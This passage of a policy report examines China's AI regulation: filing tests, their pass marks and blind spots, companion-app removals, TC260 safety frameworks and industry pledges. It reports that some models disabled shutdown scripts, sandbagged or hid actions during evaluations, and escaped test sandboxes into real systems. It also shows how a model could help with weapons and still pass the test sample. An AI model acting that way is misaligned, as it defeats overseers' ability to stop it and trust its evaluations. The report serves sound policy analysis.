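| Answers, checked by people | 1,000 questions | At least 90% acceptable | 929 of 1,000 (92.9%) | Pass |
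| Answers, checked by software | 1,000 questions | At least 90% acceptable | 906 of 1,000 (90.6%) | Pass |
| Questions the model must refuse | 300 questions | At least 95% refused | 287 of 300 (95.7%) | Pass |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions | At most 5% refused | 19 of 300 (6.3%) | Fail |

The model fails the output assessment because it refused 19 questions it should have answered, and the limit is 15. Every result in this assessment has to meet its threshold.

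The start-up retrains the model to refuse less often. It now refuses only 12 of the 300 legitimate questions (4%), but it refuses 283 of the 300 forbidden ones (94.3%), two short of the 285 it needs. After another round of retraining, it refuses 14 legitimate questions (4.7%) and 286 forbidden ones (95.3%). If at least 90% of its answers to the main question bank are still acceptable, the model passes. The company can then submit its report, and the provincial office begins its own tests.

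The 90% rate applies to the model's output before any further processing, so a start-up with a poor model and an excellent filter would still fail. The requirement is fairly modest, though, since it allows up to 100 unacceptable answers in 1,000.

### Which risks the tests miss

None of the 31 risks refers to biological or chemical weapons, hacking or loss of control. A cautious company would probably put a question about making a poison under the promotion of terrorism, or under harm to another person's health. But the standard doesn't require it to, and promoting terrorism is different from providing technical help with an attack.

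Even if a company did include such questions, a model could fail all of them and still pass, because the standard sets no minimum pass rate for individual risks. Suppose a bank of 2,000 questions has 50 on terrorism, the minimum, and all 50 ask for help with weapons. A random sample of 1,000 would contain about 25 of them. A model that gave that help every time but made no other mistakes would score about 97.5% and pass. The separate refusal test is stricter, but a sample of 300 from a bank of 500 with the minimum 20 terrorism questions would contain about 12 of them. The model may get up to 15 wrong, so it could fail all 12 and still pass.

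Officials could still reject such a model, because their own tests don't have to use the company's calculations. The content of these tests is not public. All the insiders Bit Wise interviewed expected content security to be the main concern, but the interviews predate the current standard.

The tests also examine a model's answers, not its abilities. A model that could explain how to cultivate a dangerous virus would pass if it refused to do so. Refusal gives some protection when the model is a chatbot that the company hosts and monitors. It is much weaker evidence of safety for a model whose weights the company plans to publish, or for an agent, which uses software tools to carry out tasks over many steps. Question banks contain no such tasks. TC260 published a 90-page report on agent security in spring 2026 and proposed eight new standards, six of them for the next one to two years, according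 to AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026).

TC260 developed the standard from a February 2024 technical document that included an instruction for providers to "pay close attention to the long-term risks" of the technology (AGORA's translation, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Technical Documentation)*). The finished standard omits this instruction. Chinese guidance on catastrophic risk was growing more detailed, but the text that companies use to obtain approval came to cover it less.

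### Duties and penalties after launch

Once the start-up has its filing number, it must display the number and the model's name prominently in the app or on its product page. It is legally responsible, as the producer, for what the chatbot generates. It must also protect users' data, handle complaints, and take measures against addiction among minors. Under the standard, it must suspend users who repeatedly enter prohibited material, reassess the model after important updates, and have staff monitor the service. Officials may inspect the company and ask it to explain its training data and algorithms.

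One of these duties does concern catastrophic misuse. If the company discovers illegal content, it has to stop generating it, correct the model through further training and report to the authorities. If it discovers that a user is using the service for something illegal, it has to restrict or suspend that user, keep records and report the case. This duty would clearly cover someone seeking help with a biological weapon, but it applies only once the company notices the misuse. The Measures do not require the company to report a dangerous capability it finds in its own tests, or an accident inside the lab.

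The Measures rely on the penalties in other laws, such as the Cybersecurity Law, and set no fines of their own. Where those laws don't cover a violation, officials can issue a warning, criticise the company publicly or order it to correct the problem. If the company refuses, or the case is serious, they can order it to suspend the service. Criminal cases go to the courts. The CAC can also have other agencies take technical measures against services from abroad, which in practice means blocking them.

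Officials also run enforcement campaigns. In July 2026 the CAC announced that the first phase of a campaign against abuses of AI applications had dealt with more than 14,000 AI products and removed over six million items of illegal information, according to the law firm Merits & Tree's *人工智能月刊* (July 2026). Even three months later, there were only 2,200 filed services and registered apps, so most of the 14,000 were probably small products that had never been filed or registered. The campaign is good evidence that the state enforces its rules on AI content, but weak evidence of how it treats the frontier labs.

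### Regulating services and regulating models

The Interim Measures apply to generative AI services offered to the public in mainland China. They expressly exclude companies, universities and other bodies that develop or use generative AI without offering it to that public. A rule that regulated models rather than services would apply because of how a developer trained a system or what that system can do, even if no customer ever used it.

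The exclusion leaves several activities outside filing:

- **Development and internal use.** A lab can train a model and use it for its own research without filing, even to help build the next model, as DeepSeek does. If a model escaped its developers' control during that work, it would do so before any official had tested it.
- **Services abroad.** The Measures do not apply to a Chinese company's foreign customers. Bit Wise suggested that some companies might launch overseas first while they waited for approval at home.
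- **Published weights.** Putting a model's weights online is not in itself a service to the public. A company that downloads them and builds a Chinese chatbot becomes a provider with a provider's duties, but a user abroad, or someone running the model privately, does not.

Loss of control and some of the worst misuse could begin in these places. Someone trying to make a pathogen, for example, would have good reason to use a downloaded model rather than a monitored chatbot.

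A company that intends to launch in China still has to follow the rules on training data while it develops the model. All four labs have filed services, so this preparation may also shape the models they sell abroad or publish. In April 2026 the industry ministry and nine other institutions went further and issued measures on ethics review. Universities, research institutes and companies must set up ethics committees to review AI projects before they proceed, and certain high-risk projects need an additional expert review. A company may also send its projects to an outside review centre. According to AI Safety in China, the effect of the measures will depend on standards for implementing them, which CAICT and another institute were still planning. The state could use ethics review to supervise development, but the review does not yet include tests comparable to those for a chatbot.

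Regulators could also use filing to govern frontier risks. They already have access to public services before launch and can keep them offline, which Bit Wise considered a potentially formidable tool for this purpose. If TC260 added questions on pathogens and cyberattacks to the standard, with a separate pass mark, officials could apply them through the existing procedure, though that procedure would still not cover companies' internal use of their models.

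### Launches and removals in 2023

The rules began to affect products before the Interim Measures took effect. On 31 July 2023 a leading app store operator announced the removal of nearly 100 apps offering ChatGPT-related services. It told developers that they lacked the licences required in China, according to the law firm Han Kun's *生成式人工智能服务算法备案和安全评估要求初步分析* (2023). The operator cited earlier rules on "deep synthesis" (AI-generated media), not the Measures, which took effect two weeks later. The removals therefore show the combined effect of old and new rules.

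Sheehan reports that regulators withheld acceptance, which implies that some Chinese companies had to hold back chatbots they would otherwise have released. It is not known how many companies waited, how long they waited, or what they changed in the meantime. Because regulators were mainly concerned with content security, a delay in 2023 is weak evidence that any company made a model safer against catastrophic misuse. The delays do show that Beijing was willing to slow domestic companies just as they were trying to catch up with ChatGPT.

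### Labels on AI-generated content

The Interim Measures already required providers to label generated images and video, and more detailed labelling rules have applied since September 2025. In February 2026 the internet regulators acted against false information spread without AI labels, as Merits & Tree's February issue reported. The compliance vendor Tech Jacks Solutions says they penalised 13,421 accounts, but this figure has no independent confirmation.

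Companies can follow the labelling rule cheaply, and officials can check compliance by looking at the product. But the penalties fell on accounts that posted content, so they are better evidence about users and platforms than about labs. Labelling addresses the risk of deception, for example by helping people recognise a forged video, but it doesn't stop a model from helping with an attack.

### The withdrawal of AI companions

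The clearest change in large AI companies' conduct came in summer 2026. On 10 April, the CAC and four other agencies issued rules, effective 15 July, for services that imitate a person and maintain an emotional relationship with the user. Tencent removed custom characters from its Yuanbao chatbot on 30 June. In early July, Alibaba and ByteDance announced that they would remove them from Qwen and Doubao on 15 July, according to Just Security's *China's First AI Companion Rules Draw a New Line* (2026). In March, Doubao had about 345 million monthly users and Qwen about 166 million.

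Doubao and Qwen had let users create their own characters, which the companies called agents. Some users had modelled theirs on dead relatives or come to see them as partners. After 15 July nobody could create or talk to these characters, though the general-purpose assistants stayed online. TechNode's *ByteDance's Doubao and Alibaba's Qwen to shut down AI agent features* (2026) reported that users could still view the characters' settings and chat histories until 15 October, but would not be able to recover them after that.

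The rules prohibit providers from catering to users in ways that make them emotionally dependent or damage their real relationships. Providers must remind users after two hours to take a break, and must intervene when someone appears suicidal. They may not offer virtual partners or relatives to minors, and children under 14 need a parent's consent to use other human-like services. Providers must assess safety at launch, after major changes, and when a service reaches a million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. App stores must check that the provider has filed the assessment. Penalties range from warnings to fines and suspension of the service.

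The companies gave different explanations. Doubao's notice mentioned only "product function adjustments", according to The Next Web (2026), and neither ByteDance nor Alibaba answered Caixin's questions for *Alibaba, ByteDance Pull Persona Chatbots as China Tightens AI Rules* (2026). But Yicai Global's *ByteDance, Alibaba Rile Users With End to Human-Like AI Agent Features* reported that both cited uncertainty about the new rules. Trivium China's *ByteDance joins Ali in pulling AI agents offline* (2026) said Alibaba was taking the features offline until it worked out how to comply. Three competitors are unlikely to have independently reconsidered emotional dependence within about two weeks, so the rules are by far the most plausible cause.

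The companies went further than the final rules required. The rules do not ban companions for adults, and officials had softened the draft, which covered all human-like AI and required a person to take over the conversation in an emergency. The final version covers only "sustained emotional interaction" and exempts ordinary assistants. It was still unclear what counted as sustained emotional interaction, and for companies of this size, removing a secondary feature was safer than guessing.

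It is less clear how much this protected users. ByteDance directed Doubao's users to Maoxiang, its separate companion app, which reportedly had its own review and anti-addiction system. But Maoxiang's privacy policy of 15 July said only that the app "may" verify ages, and a child could avoid the mode for minors by registering with an adult's details. Smaller companion apps stayed online. Just Security points out that the safety assessment has no separate score for emotional dependence, the harm that the rules target. By the end of October, the CAC's newest batch of filed services included one for human-like interaction, so companies can get approval for such products.

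This episode meets the second condition for regulation to substitute for belief, since Alibaba did something under the rules that it would almost certainly not have done without them. It also shows how fast a large company can act when its main product could be at stake. But the risk was emotional dependence, and Alibaba could do without the feature. Withholding a flagship model because it might help to make a weapon would be a much bigger loss, and no Chinese service rule has yet required a company to do that.

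### The American suspension of Fable 5

The US government could also stop a particular model, although it did not require every chatbot to go through a filing process like China's. In June 2026 a US order suspended Claude Fable 5, a model made by Anthropic.

The CAC reviews every covered service before launch, even when nobody has a particular concern about it, but it looks mainly for prohibited content. A suspension requires officials to decide that a specific model is a problem, which might not happen until people are already using it. A suspension can interrupt a lab's most advanced product, but it does not establish routine tests that every competitor must pass.

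The order also complicates the contrast between Chinese labs under state control and American labs guided by their leaders' convictions. Even at Amodei's company, the US government overrode the decision to offer a model, though the series continued with Claude Fable 5.2 later in the year. Whatever its leader believed, any American lab planning a release after June 2026 had to consider what the US government might do.

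## What Chinese policy says about catastrophic risk

Since September 2024, Chinese officials have written in growing detail about loss of control and AI-assisted weapons. Their most detailed passages are in guidance that is not legally binding. China still has no general AI law, and officials have only begun to draft a mandatory safety standard for AI agents.

### Three versions of one framework

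TC260 has issued a version of its AI Safety Governance Framework every September since 2024. The first version covered flaws in the technology, dangers in how people use it, and wider effects on society. The dangers of use included helping people who seek knowledge of nuclear or biochemical weapons, according to Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*. The drafters also wrote that nobody could rule out a future AI that obtains outside resources, copies itself, becomes self-aware and competes with people for control. This was the first explicit loss-of-control scenario in such a framework, according to *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times.

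In the second version, published in September 2025, the drafters added a sudden and unexpectedly large leap in intelligence to this scenario. They also made "trusted application, preventing loss of control" one of the framework's principles. The CAC later published an interpretation on its website in which an expert describes the principle as a guard against threats to human survival, including "AI breaking loose".

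The second version also went further on weapons. The drafters warned that extremists could obtain knowledge of nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons through retrieval-augmented generation, a technique in which a model looks up documents and uses them in its answers. Sheehan and Singer report that the drafters proposed, among other remedies, leaving sensitive data on these weapons out of training. This would only partly address the danger, because a model that can search outside documents may find what its developers left out. The drafters also feared that open weights would make it easier for criminals to train "malicious models". In response, they proposed only better assessment of how flaws spread from one model to others, which Sheehan and Singer found unsatisfying.

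TC260 released the third version on 14 September 2026. The biggest change is that the drafters now describe loss of control partly through reported incidents. In TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), a box on unexpected autonomous behaviour lists three kinds of case:

- Some models refused an order to shut down and kept working by changing or disabling the shutdown script.
- Some noticed that they were in an evaluation and deliberately performed worse or concealed what they had done.
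- Some broke out of an isolated test environment and into real outside systems to improve their test scores.

The drafters name no company, but the last case closely resembles the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face by OpenAI agents that had escaped a test. They conclude that such behaviour casts doubt on whether people can control and interrupt models and whether safety evaluations work. The doubt about evaluations also applies to China's own filing procedure, in which officials judge a model by its answers to test questions.

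In the preface, TC260 says AI already shows signs of recursively improving itself, and calls for vigilance about whether its speed and direction will exceed what people can foresee and control. Liang Wenfeng described the same process to DeepSeek's investors as the fastest route to AGI. The preface contains no request for labs to stop or slow this work.

The third version has a separate heading for cyberattacks. The drafters warn that attackers can now run complex operations by giving commands in ordinary language. They also describe an agent that, while pursuing a legitimate task, forms the intention to attack on its own and breaches other systems without human orders. They write that in a severe case this could cause a widespread incident without warning.

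TC260 criticises closed models because outsiders can't easily audit their safeguards, and open models because users can remove the safeguards and the developer can't update every copy. It also calls for research into shared norms on "catastrophic risks" from AI, in a sentence that puts innovation first.

### Who writes the guidance

TC260 worked on the third version under the CAC's direction with the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies, the CAC's Data and Technology Support Centre, and other institutes and companies, according to 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). OhmyNews' *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을*, a Korean opinion piece, puts the number of participating institutes, universities and companies at 26. The computer emergency centre CNCERT-CC had organised the drafting of the previous version a year earlier.

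Staff of the two named institutes explained the new version on state television, according to 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026). Li Yangchun of the academy described an evaluation system that combines companies' self-assessment, third-party checks and spot checks by regulators. Wang Zhiwei of the CAC's centre said that China urgently needed routine professional testing for contaminated training data, backdoors in open-source components and the strength of models' guardrails. If a regulator's own technical centre still lacks routine tests of guardrails, officials can hardly know how well a lab's safeguards would withstand someone seeking help with an attack.

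Companies take part too, but the second version acknowledges Alibaba and Huawei without listing who wrote what. Alibaba may have worked on cloud security and not on the passages about weapons, though its staff would at least have known early what worried the regulator. No single lab is likely to dominate the work on standards that follows from the framework, because so many organisations participate. When TC260's AI safety group met in May 2026 to discuss 16 proposed national standards, more than 200 organisations sent representatives, according to Trivium China's *China holds major AI safety standards meeting* (2026).

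Sheehan and Singer concluded in 2025 that the main audience for these texts was domestic, partly because the first version had already led to Chinese technical standards. TC260 also issues official English translations, and it released the third version shortly before Xi Jinping met Donald Trump in Washington, which could suggest that officials write for foreign governments. But TC260 released all three versions during China's annual cybersecurity week in September, which explains the timing better than the summit does.

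### Xi's speeches and the CAC's warnings

Senior leaders took up the subject more slowly. In January 2025, Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang told the Davos meeting that unchecked international competition in AI was a "gray rhino", a likely danger that people neglect. AI Safety in China reported that he also compared safety to a car's brakes, without which a driver can't safely accelerate.

Xi raised loss of control at a Politburo study session in January 2026, while discussing future technologies in general. His opening keynote at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July contained his first known mention of loss of control specific to AI, according to Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies in DigiChina's *Forum*. In the English text that MIRI quotes, he urged his audience to "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". He also called for laws, technical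 monitoring, early warning and emergency response. Premier Li Qiang had warned in June that humanity could lose control if governments delayed regulation, according to the OECD's *Chinese Premier Warns of AI Risks, Urges Global Regulation* (2026), a machine-written summary.

Xi addressed governments and officials and did not assign any tasks to labs. But Samm Sacks of New America observed in the same forum that companies interpret such speeches as policy guidance and may benefit from following them. Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China expected more testing of capabilities before release and stricter rules on what Chinese companies may release. Xi reaffirmed China's support for open-source AI, so he gave labs no signal to stop publishing model weights.

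The CAC became more specific on 1 September, when Wang Lihong, a senior official, called for particular vigilance about frontier models that escape sandboxes (isolated test environments), get round safety limits and attack real systems. This comes from *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, The Standard's version of the Reuters report. A 10 September headline in Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* (2026) indicates that the CAC had also flagged risks from AI in biology.

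Some officials worry mainly about foreign models. State Security Minister Chen Yixin wrote on 13 September that advanced American models such as Anthropic's Mythos could threaten China's critical infrastructure. A Chinese lab could read his warning as a reason to catch up, since China would need strong models of its own to defend against hacking by foreign ones.

### Talks with the United States

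The Chinese and US governments have discussed AI at three meetings of their leaders in 2026, without agreeing to slow its development. A commentary from Fudan University (2026) credits the May summit in Beijing with making the dialogue on AI more pragmatic. The September summit in Washington produced an "incident line" for AI emergencies, but Xi did not agree to a slowdown, according to the Brussels Times commentary *The seemingly irrelevant Xi-Trump summit points to an increasingly relevant N-2 problem*.

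Chinese state media had already rejected the idea when American lab heads proposed it. CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* reports that China Daily called their appeals a "coordinated play" to preserve American dominance. The next day, ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026) reported, a foreign ministry spokesman said that governments must promptly strengthen safeguards to keep AI from "getting out of control". Beijing can hold both positions because it wants safeguards while it catches up but is suspicious of any pause that would preserve the American lead.

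At talks in Shenzhen in November, Xi again called for AI to remain under human control, while Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). None of the reported results of these meetings requires a lab to test or withhold a model.

### What the texts ask of a lab

The requests range from specific engineering measures to general vigilance, and the specific ones mostly lack legal force.

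| Text | What it asks of a lab | Force |
|---|---|---|
| Framework 1.0, September 2024 | Follow general guidelines on managing risk | None |
| Framework 2.0, September 2025 | Leave weapons data out of training; build circuit breakers; be able to return to an earlier version of a model | None |
| TC260's emergency guidelines, September 2025 | Classify and grade AI incidents, and respond accordingly | Recommended practice |
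| Policy on AI agents, May 2026 | Detect, block and recover from improper behaviour by agents; leave final decisions to users | Government policy; penalties unclear |
| Xi's speech, July 2026 | Nothing directly | Political direction |
| CAC official's remarks, September 2026 | Vigilance about models that escape tests | None |
| Framework 3.0, September 2026 | Build safety into every stage from design to withdrawal | None, but regulators can use it as a yardstick |
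| Mandatory standard on agent safety | Still in drafting | Binding once in force |

Before the framework becomes a standard, it could affect companies mainly as a benchmark that regulators use to assess them. Wen Yuheng, a law professor at the China University of Political Science and Law, said in 杭州网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026) that the framework is not compulsory, but that regulators can measure companies against it, so companies should make sure they meet it. He added that following it voluntarily would earn users' trust. Regulators can pressure companies to follow the framework because they already control access to the Chinese market, though Wen gave no example of a company that had suffered for ignoring it.

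Alibaba announced that it had removed hacking data from Qwen4-Max's training data, a step similar to the one the drafters proposed for weapons data in 2025. Alibaba may have followed the guidance, but it also contributed to it and may have recommended what its engineers already intended to do.

The agent policy of May 2026 is closer to regulation. The CAC, the economic planning agency and the industry ministry jointly issued it and named "operational loss of control" as a security risk. Brian Tse of Concordia AI told Reuters that the mandatory standard now being drafted would be the first of its kind in the world. Beijing relies on duties for developers, state-backed standards, security assessments and outside testing. It has not proposed placing independent monitors inside AI companies, a measure Anthropic has advocated.

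Preparations for an emergency are less developed. The national emergency response plan, revised in early 2025, lists AI safety among the hazards authorities must prepare for. TC260's guidelines explain how to classify and report incidents but do not explicitly address catastrophic risk, according to AI Safety in China. The guidelines could help officials coordinate after a model escaped control, but they don't require a lab to have a tested way of stopping it.

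### The AI law that has not arrived

The State Council, China's cabinet, announced plans for an AI law in 2023. The national legislature included AI legislation in its work plans for 2025 and 2026 but had published no official draft by August 2026, according to The Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance*. That month, Sun Xiaobo, the foreign ministry's senior official for AI, told a United Nations meeting that China was accelerating research into broader legislation. Lawmakers have added an AI clause to the Cybersecurity Law, which gives AI governance a statutory basis but creates no new duties for developers.

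Scholars have written their own draft AI laws. One, led by the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, would have a dedicated regulator license high-risk AI activities and would create special obligations for foundation models, the general-purpose systems on which other products run. Another, the *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China (Scholars' Draft)*, covers the development of AI as well as its provision and use, and would require developers to prevent and control ethical risks. Such a law could cover models that a lab uses only internally, which the filing rules exclude.

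Zhou Hui, who led the academy's draft, has gone furthest in addressing catastrophic risk. In a 2025 essay, he cited scientists' warnings that superintelligent systems could threaten human survival. He proposed a legal "safety valve" that would let the State Council temporarily suspend the development or deployment of a dangerous technology, under strict conditions to prevent abuse. AI Safety in China reports that Zhou acknowledged that Chinese lawyers had not reached a consensus on whether the country needs a comprehensive AI law now. His essay strongly suggests that a prominent scholar can discuss human extinction in China, but his proposal is weak evidence of what the legislature will adopt.

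Officials can already suspend a public service that breaks the rules. The power Zhou proposes would also cover development, and officials could use it before a model had broken any content rule. It would therefore be much better suited to addressing loss of control than the existing penalties.

### A template from Shanghai

In July 2025, Concordia AI and the state-backed Shanghai AI Lab published a more practical proposal, the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework. It is a voluntary template for a company's own safety framework. A lab that adopted it would identify severe risks, set thresholds, analyse and evaluate its models, reduce the risks it found, and assign responsibility for the process. The risks include cyberattacks, biological and chemical misuse, and loss of control.

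The thresholds are yellow lines, which give early warning that a model is approaching a dangerous capability, and red lines, which mark risks that the lab must not accept. To assess a model against them, the lab considers where it will run, who or what could cause harm, and which capabilities would make the harm possible.

Suppose a lab finds that its new model can correct mistakes in a procedure for growing a dangerous virus. If the model crosses only the yellow line, the lab strengthens its safeguards and restricts who can use it. If it crosses the red line, the lab suspends deployment, development or both. A model below both lines can go into ordinary use, though the lab keeps monitoring it.

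The Shanghai template sets in advance what a lab must do after a given test result, so a manager who wants to launch anyway would have to break a stated rule. TC260's guidance has nothing as direct for deciding on a particular release. But a lab using the template still has to choose good tests and obey the results, and neither TC260 nor the organisation behind the template can force DeepSeek or Moonshot to do so. Adoption could therefore depend on whether a company's leaders are worried enough to do more than regulators require.

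The template also weakens the explanation that Chinese companies are reluctant to publish safety frameworks because doing so would intrude on the state's role. Shanghai AI Lab evidently felt free to propose detailed thresholds, though as a state-backed institute it may have more freedom to do this than a private company.

### What officials mean by "control"

Observers disagree about how much of this official language concerns the catastrophes that worry researchers abroad. Tse says that Chinese and American experts largely agree on the risks and differ in "how risks are framed and prioritised". Hong Yanqing, a professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, counted the treatment of extreme risks among the most important changes in the second TC260 framework. Xiaomeng Lu of Eurasia Group argues that Beijing began to take the safety of the underlying models more seriously as Chinese models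 approached the frontier. While those models lagged, she says, officials saw their safety as a distant problem and thought that rules for applications would be enough. She leaves open whether the shift is strategic or opportunistic.

Others think the same words express an older concern. Arcesati notes that "controllability" in Chinese policy can refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. She doubts that Xi's speech shows concern about alignment as researchers abroad understand it. The day before the speech, the party's leading theory journal published an essay that treated preserving human judgment and power as part of human control. The commentator in OhmyNews writes that Americans fear AI will escape human control, while China fears it will escape the order of state and society.

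Parts of the third TC260 framework fit this political reading. According to OhmyNews, the drafters list threats to ideological security and "cognitive warfare" among the risks. They also classify foreign export controls as a supply-chain risk inherent in AI, although such controls are unrelated to a model's behaviour. Sheehan and Singer expected political content to remain the main driver of China's binding AI rules, and the filing standard's 31 risks support their prediction.

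But political control can't explain the passages on models that disable a shutdown script or deceive their evaluators. An operator who can't stop a model or trust its test results has a problem that would be just as serious if the model never told the public anything politically sensitive. The drafters clearly mean loss of control in the technical sense, at least in these passages.

Much of their concern, however, is with more ordinary problems than an escaped superintelligence. The drafters illustrate the principle of preventing loss of control with agents whose behaviour gets out of hand. According to AI Safety in China, TC260's long report on agents, from spring 2026, deals mainly with leaked data, unauthorised use of tools and failures that spread from one system to another. The report also recommends limits on an agent's autonomy and ways for people to intervene. These measures would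 also be useful against a much more dangerous system, if it could not get round them.

The best-known evidence for low official concern is a report that CAICT, the industry ministry's research institute, published on 24 November 2025. CAICT ranked risks by the severity of the harm, its likelihood and the maturity of the technology. It gave the highest priority to severe and likely harms that AI systems already cause. It gave medium priority to data leaks by chatbots in certain industries, because they are likely but less severe. It ranked loss of control over AGI "medium-low" because it considered the near-term likelihood and the maturity of the technology low, although it considered the possible harm very high. It still recommended long-term monitoring and technical preparation.

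CAICT therefore meant roughly what foreign researchers mean by loss of control, but thought it unlikely to happen soon. The ranking supports the view that Chinese institutions give the risk a lower priority, but it contradicts the claim that they have only political control in mind. It also predates the 2026 incidents and the third framework, and it comes from the industry ministry's side of the government, whereas a different body, the CAC, approves services. But CAICT does help decide what China tests. In the same report, it observed that foreign evaluations emphasise frontier risks and malicious intentions, while Chinese ones concentrate on compliance with domestic laws, policies and values.

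Official attention to biological and chemical weapons has been much less consistent. The second framework covers both. The government's arms control white paper of November 2025 discussed military uses of AI and warned of growing risks from combining AI with dual-use chemicals, but its sections on biological and nuclear issues did not mention risks from AI. CAICT's report did not discuss biological or chemical weapons, although CAICT's president had publicly stressed their importance. The CAC's September 2026 warning about biology may begin a more consistent policy, but so far labs have to look to the Shanghai template to learn which biological capabilities would make a model too dangerous to release.

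The mandatory standard on agent safety will show how far officials have turned their concern about control into a legal requirement. If it requires developers to prove that people can interrupt an agent even when the agent resists, Chinese law will cover part of what researchers abroad call loss of control. If it mainly extends content checks and user registration to agents, labs will be left to decide how to handle the most alarming cases described in officials' own guidance.

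## The Seoul commitments and the Chinese industry pledge

Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI signed the international Seoul commitments, promising to publish a safety framework, but none had done so when outsiders last checked. All three also signed the Chinese industry pledge, as did DeepSeek and Alibaba. The Chinese pledge has more organised follow-up than the Seoul commitments but sets no limit at which a company must stop. Neither text mentions biological weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control by name. The Seoul commitments cover "severe risks" in general, while much of the Chinese pledge is about reliability and data security.

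### What the Seoul signatories promised

The British and South Korean governments announced the commitments on 21 May 2024 with 16 signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Zhipu. According to the text in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each company undertakes to:

1. assess the risks of its frontier models before deployment and, as appropriate, before and during training;
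2. set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless the company reduced it, and explain how it chose them;
3. describe how it will keep risks below the thresholds, for example by changing a model's behaviour or protecting unreleased weights from theft;
4. decide in advance what it will do if a model reaches a threshold;
5. publish a safety framework covering these points by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025.

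The fourth promise includes a duty not to develop or deploy a model at all if the company can't keep the risk below its threshold.

Suppose a lab decides that a model would be intolerable if it let an amateur shut down a power grid. The lab has to check each new frontier model for this ability. If a model has it, the lab adds safeguards and tests whether they work. If testers can still get round them, the lab may not launch the model, even if a competitor has already launched a similar one.

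Companies still have considerable room to interpret the commitments. They cover only models that match or exceed the most advanced ones, so a Chinese lab six to eight months behind could argue that none of its models is covered. A company may also withhold details if releasing them would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the public benefit. It may change its approach over time if it explains the change publicly. No outside body has the power to check compliance or punish violations.

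Lagging behind is a poor excuse for not publishing a framework, though. Naver of South Korea and G42 of Abu Dhabi were hardly closer to the frontier than Zhipu, and both published one.

### The missing Chinese frameworks

Zhipu was the only Chinese company to sign in Seoul, although the organisers had approached others beforehand (Singer, *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, 2025). More signatories joined the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) on 7 February 2025, including MiniMax and 01.AI, according to MLex (2025). This was three days before the deadline, the opening of the Paris summit.

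METR, an American nonprofit that evaluates AI models, keeps the most useful record of compliance, a list called *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. The table groups the 20 signatories by home country, using the December 2025 version of the list. IBM had only summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung's framework covered AI that runs on devices.

| Home of the company | Signatories | Safety framework published | Partial substitute | Nothing published |
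|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 11 | Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI | IBM | Inflection AI |
| China | 3 | None | None | 01.AI, MiniMax, Zhipu |
| Elsewhere | 6 | Cohere, G42, Naver | Samsung | Mistral, Technology Innovation Institute |

Nvidia joined on the same day as MiniMax and 01.AI. An earlier version of METR's list showed Nvidia without a framework, but it had published one by December, so late joining doesn't explain the record of the other two companies.

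Sources conflict on whether Zhipu has published a framework. In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute recorded that the company had published one and was implementing it. The wording matches one of the answers companies could choose in the institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), so the entry may have come from Zhipu itself. It was almost certainly wrong. A month earlier, Elmgren, Singer and Guest (2025) had written in *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* that no Chinese signatory had fulfilled the commitments. METR still listed Zhipu as lacking a framework in December, and in July 2026 the Future of Life Institute itself wrote that Zhipu had not published one.

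The latest of these checks was in June 2026 for Zhipu and December 2025 for MiniMax and 01.AI, so any of the three could have published a framework since then.

### The Chinese pledge, clause by clause

The AIIA launched its pledge in December 2024 with 17 signatories. They included DeepSeek, Zhipu, Alibaba, MiniMax, 01.AI, Tencent, Huawei and ByteDance's cloud business, according to AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments (China AI Industry Alliance)* (2024). Five more companies had joined by July 2025: the phone makers Honor and Vivo, the telecoms manufacturer ZTE, and the cybersecurity firms Sangfor and Qi An-Xin. The total was still 22 in CAICT's *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026), published in January. Moonshot had signed neither the pledge nor the Seoul commitments.

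Singer found similar and sometimes identical wording in the two texts and concluded that the Seoul commitments had probably inspired the Chinese ones. The table compares the original versions.

| Subject | Seoul commitments | Chinese industry pledge |
|---|---|---|
| Signatories | 16 at first, later 20, from several countries | 17 at first, later 22, all Chinese |
| Limits on risk | Thresholds for intolerable severe risks, with examples | "Realistic safety risk baselines", not defined further |
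| Duty to stop | No development or deployment if risks stay above the thresholds | None |
| Red-teaming (simulated attacks on a model) | Internal and external, for severe and novel threats | By dedicated experts, before each release or update |
| Priorities in testing | Severe risks | General abilities, and performance in fields such as healthcare, finance and law |
| Transparency | A published safety framework; capabilities and limitations; more detail for governments | Governance measures, capabilities, limitations and potential risks |
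| Organisation | Assigned roles, responsibilities and resources | A named safety leader and a specialised team |
| Open weights | No specific promise | "Appropriate safety measures" |
| Security | Protection of unreleased weights, including from insiders | Protection of data and infrastructure, with penetration tests and emergency procedures |

The two texts are closest on organisation and on disclosing what a model can do, and differ most on what happens after a bad test result. A "realistic safety risk baseline" could be a threshold for help with biological weapons or, equally, a maximum rate of wrong medical answers. A company could find a dangerous ability during testing and still release the model without breaking an explicit promise in the Chinese pledge.

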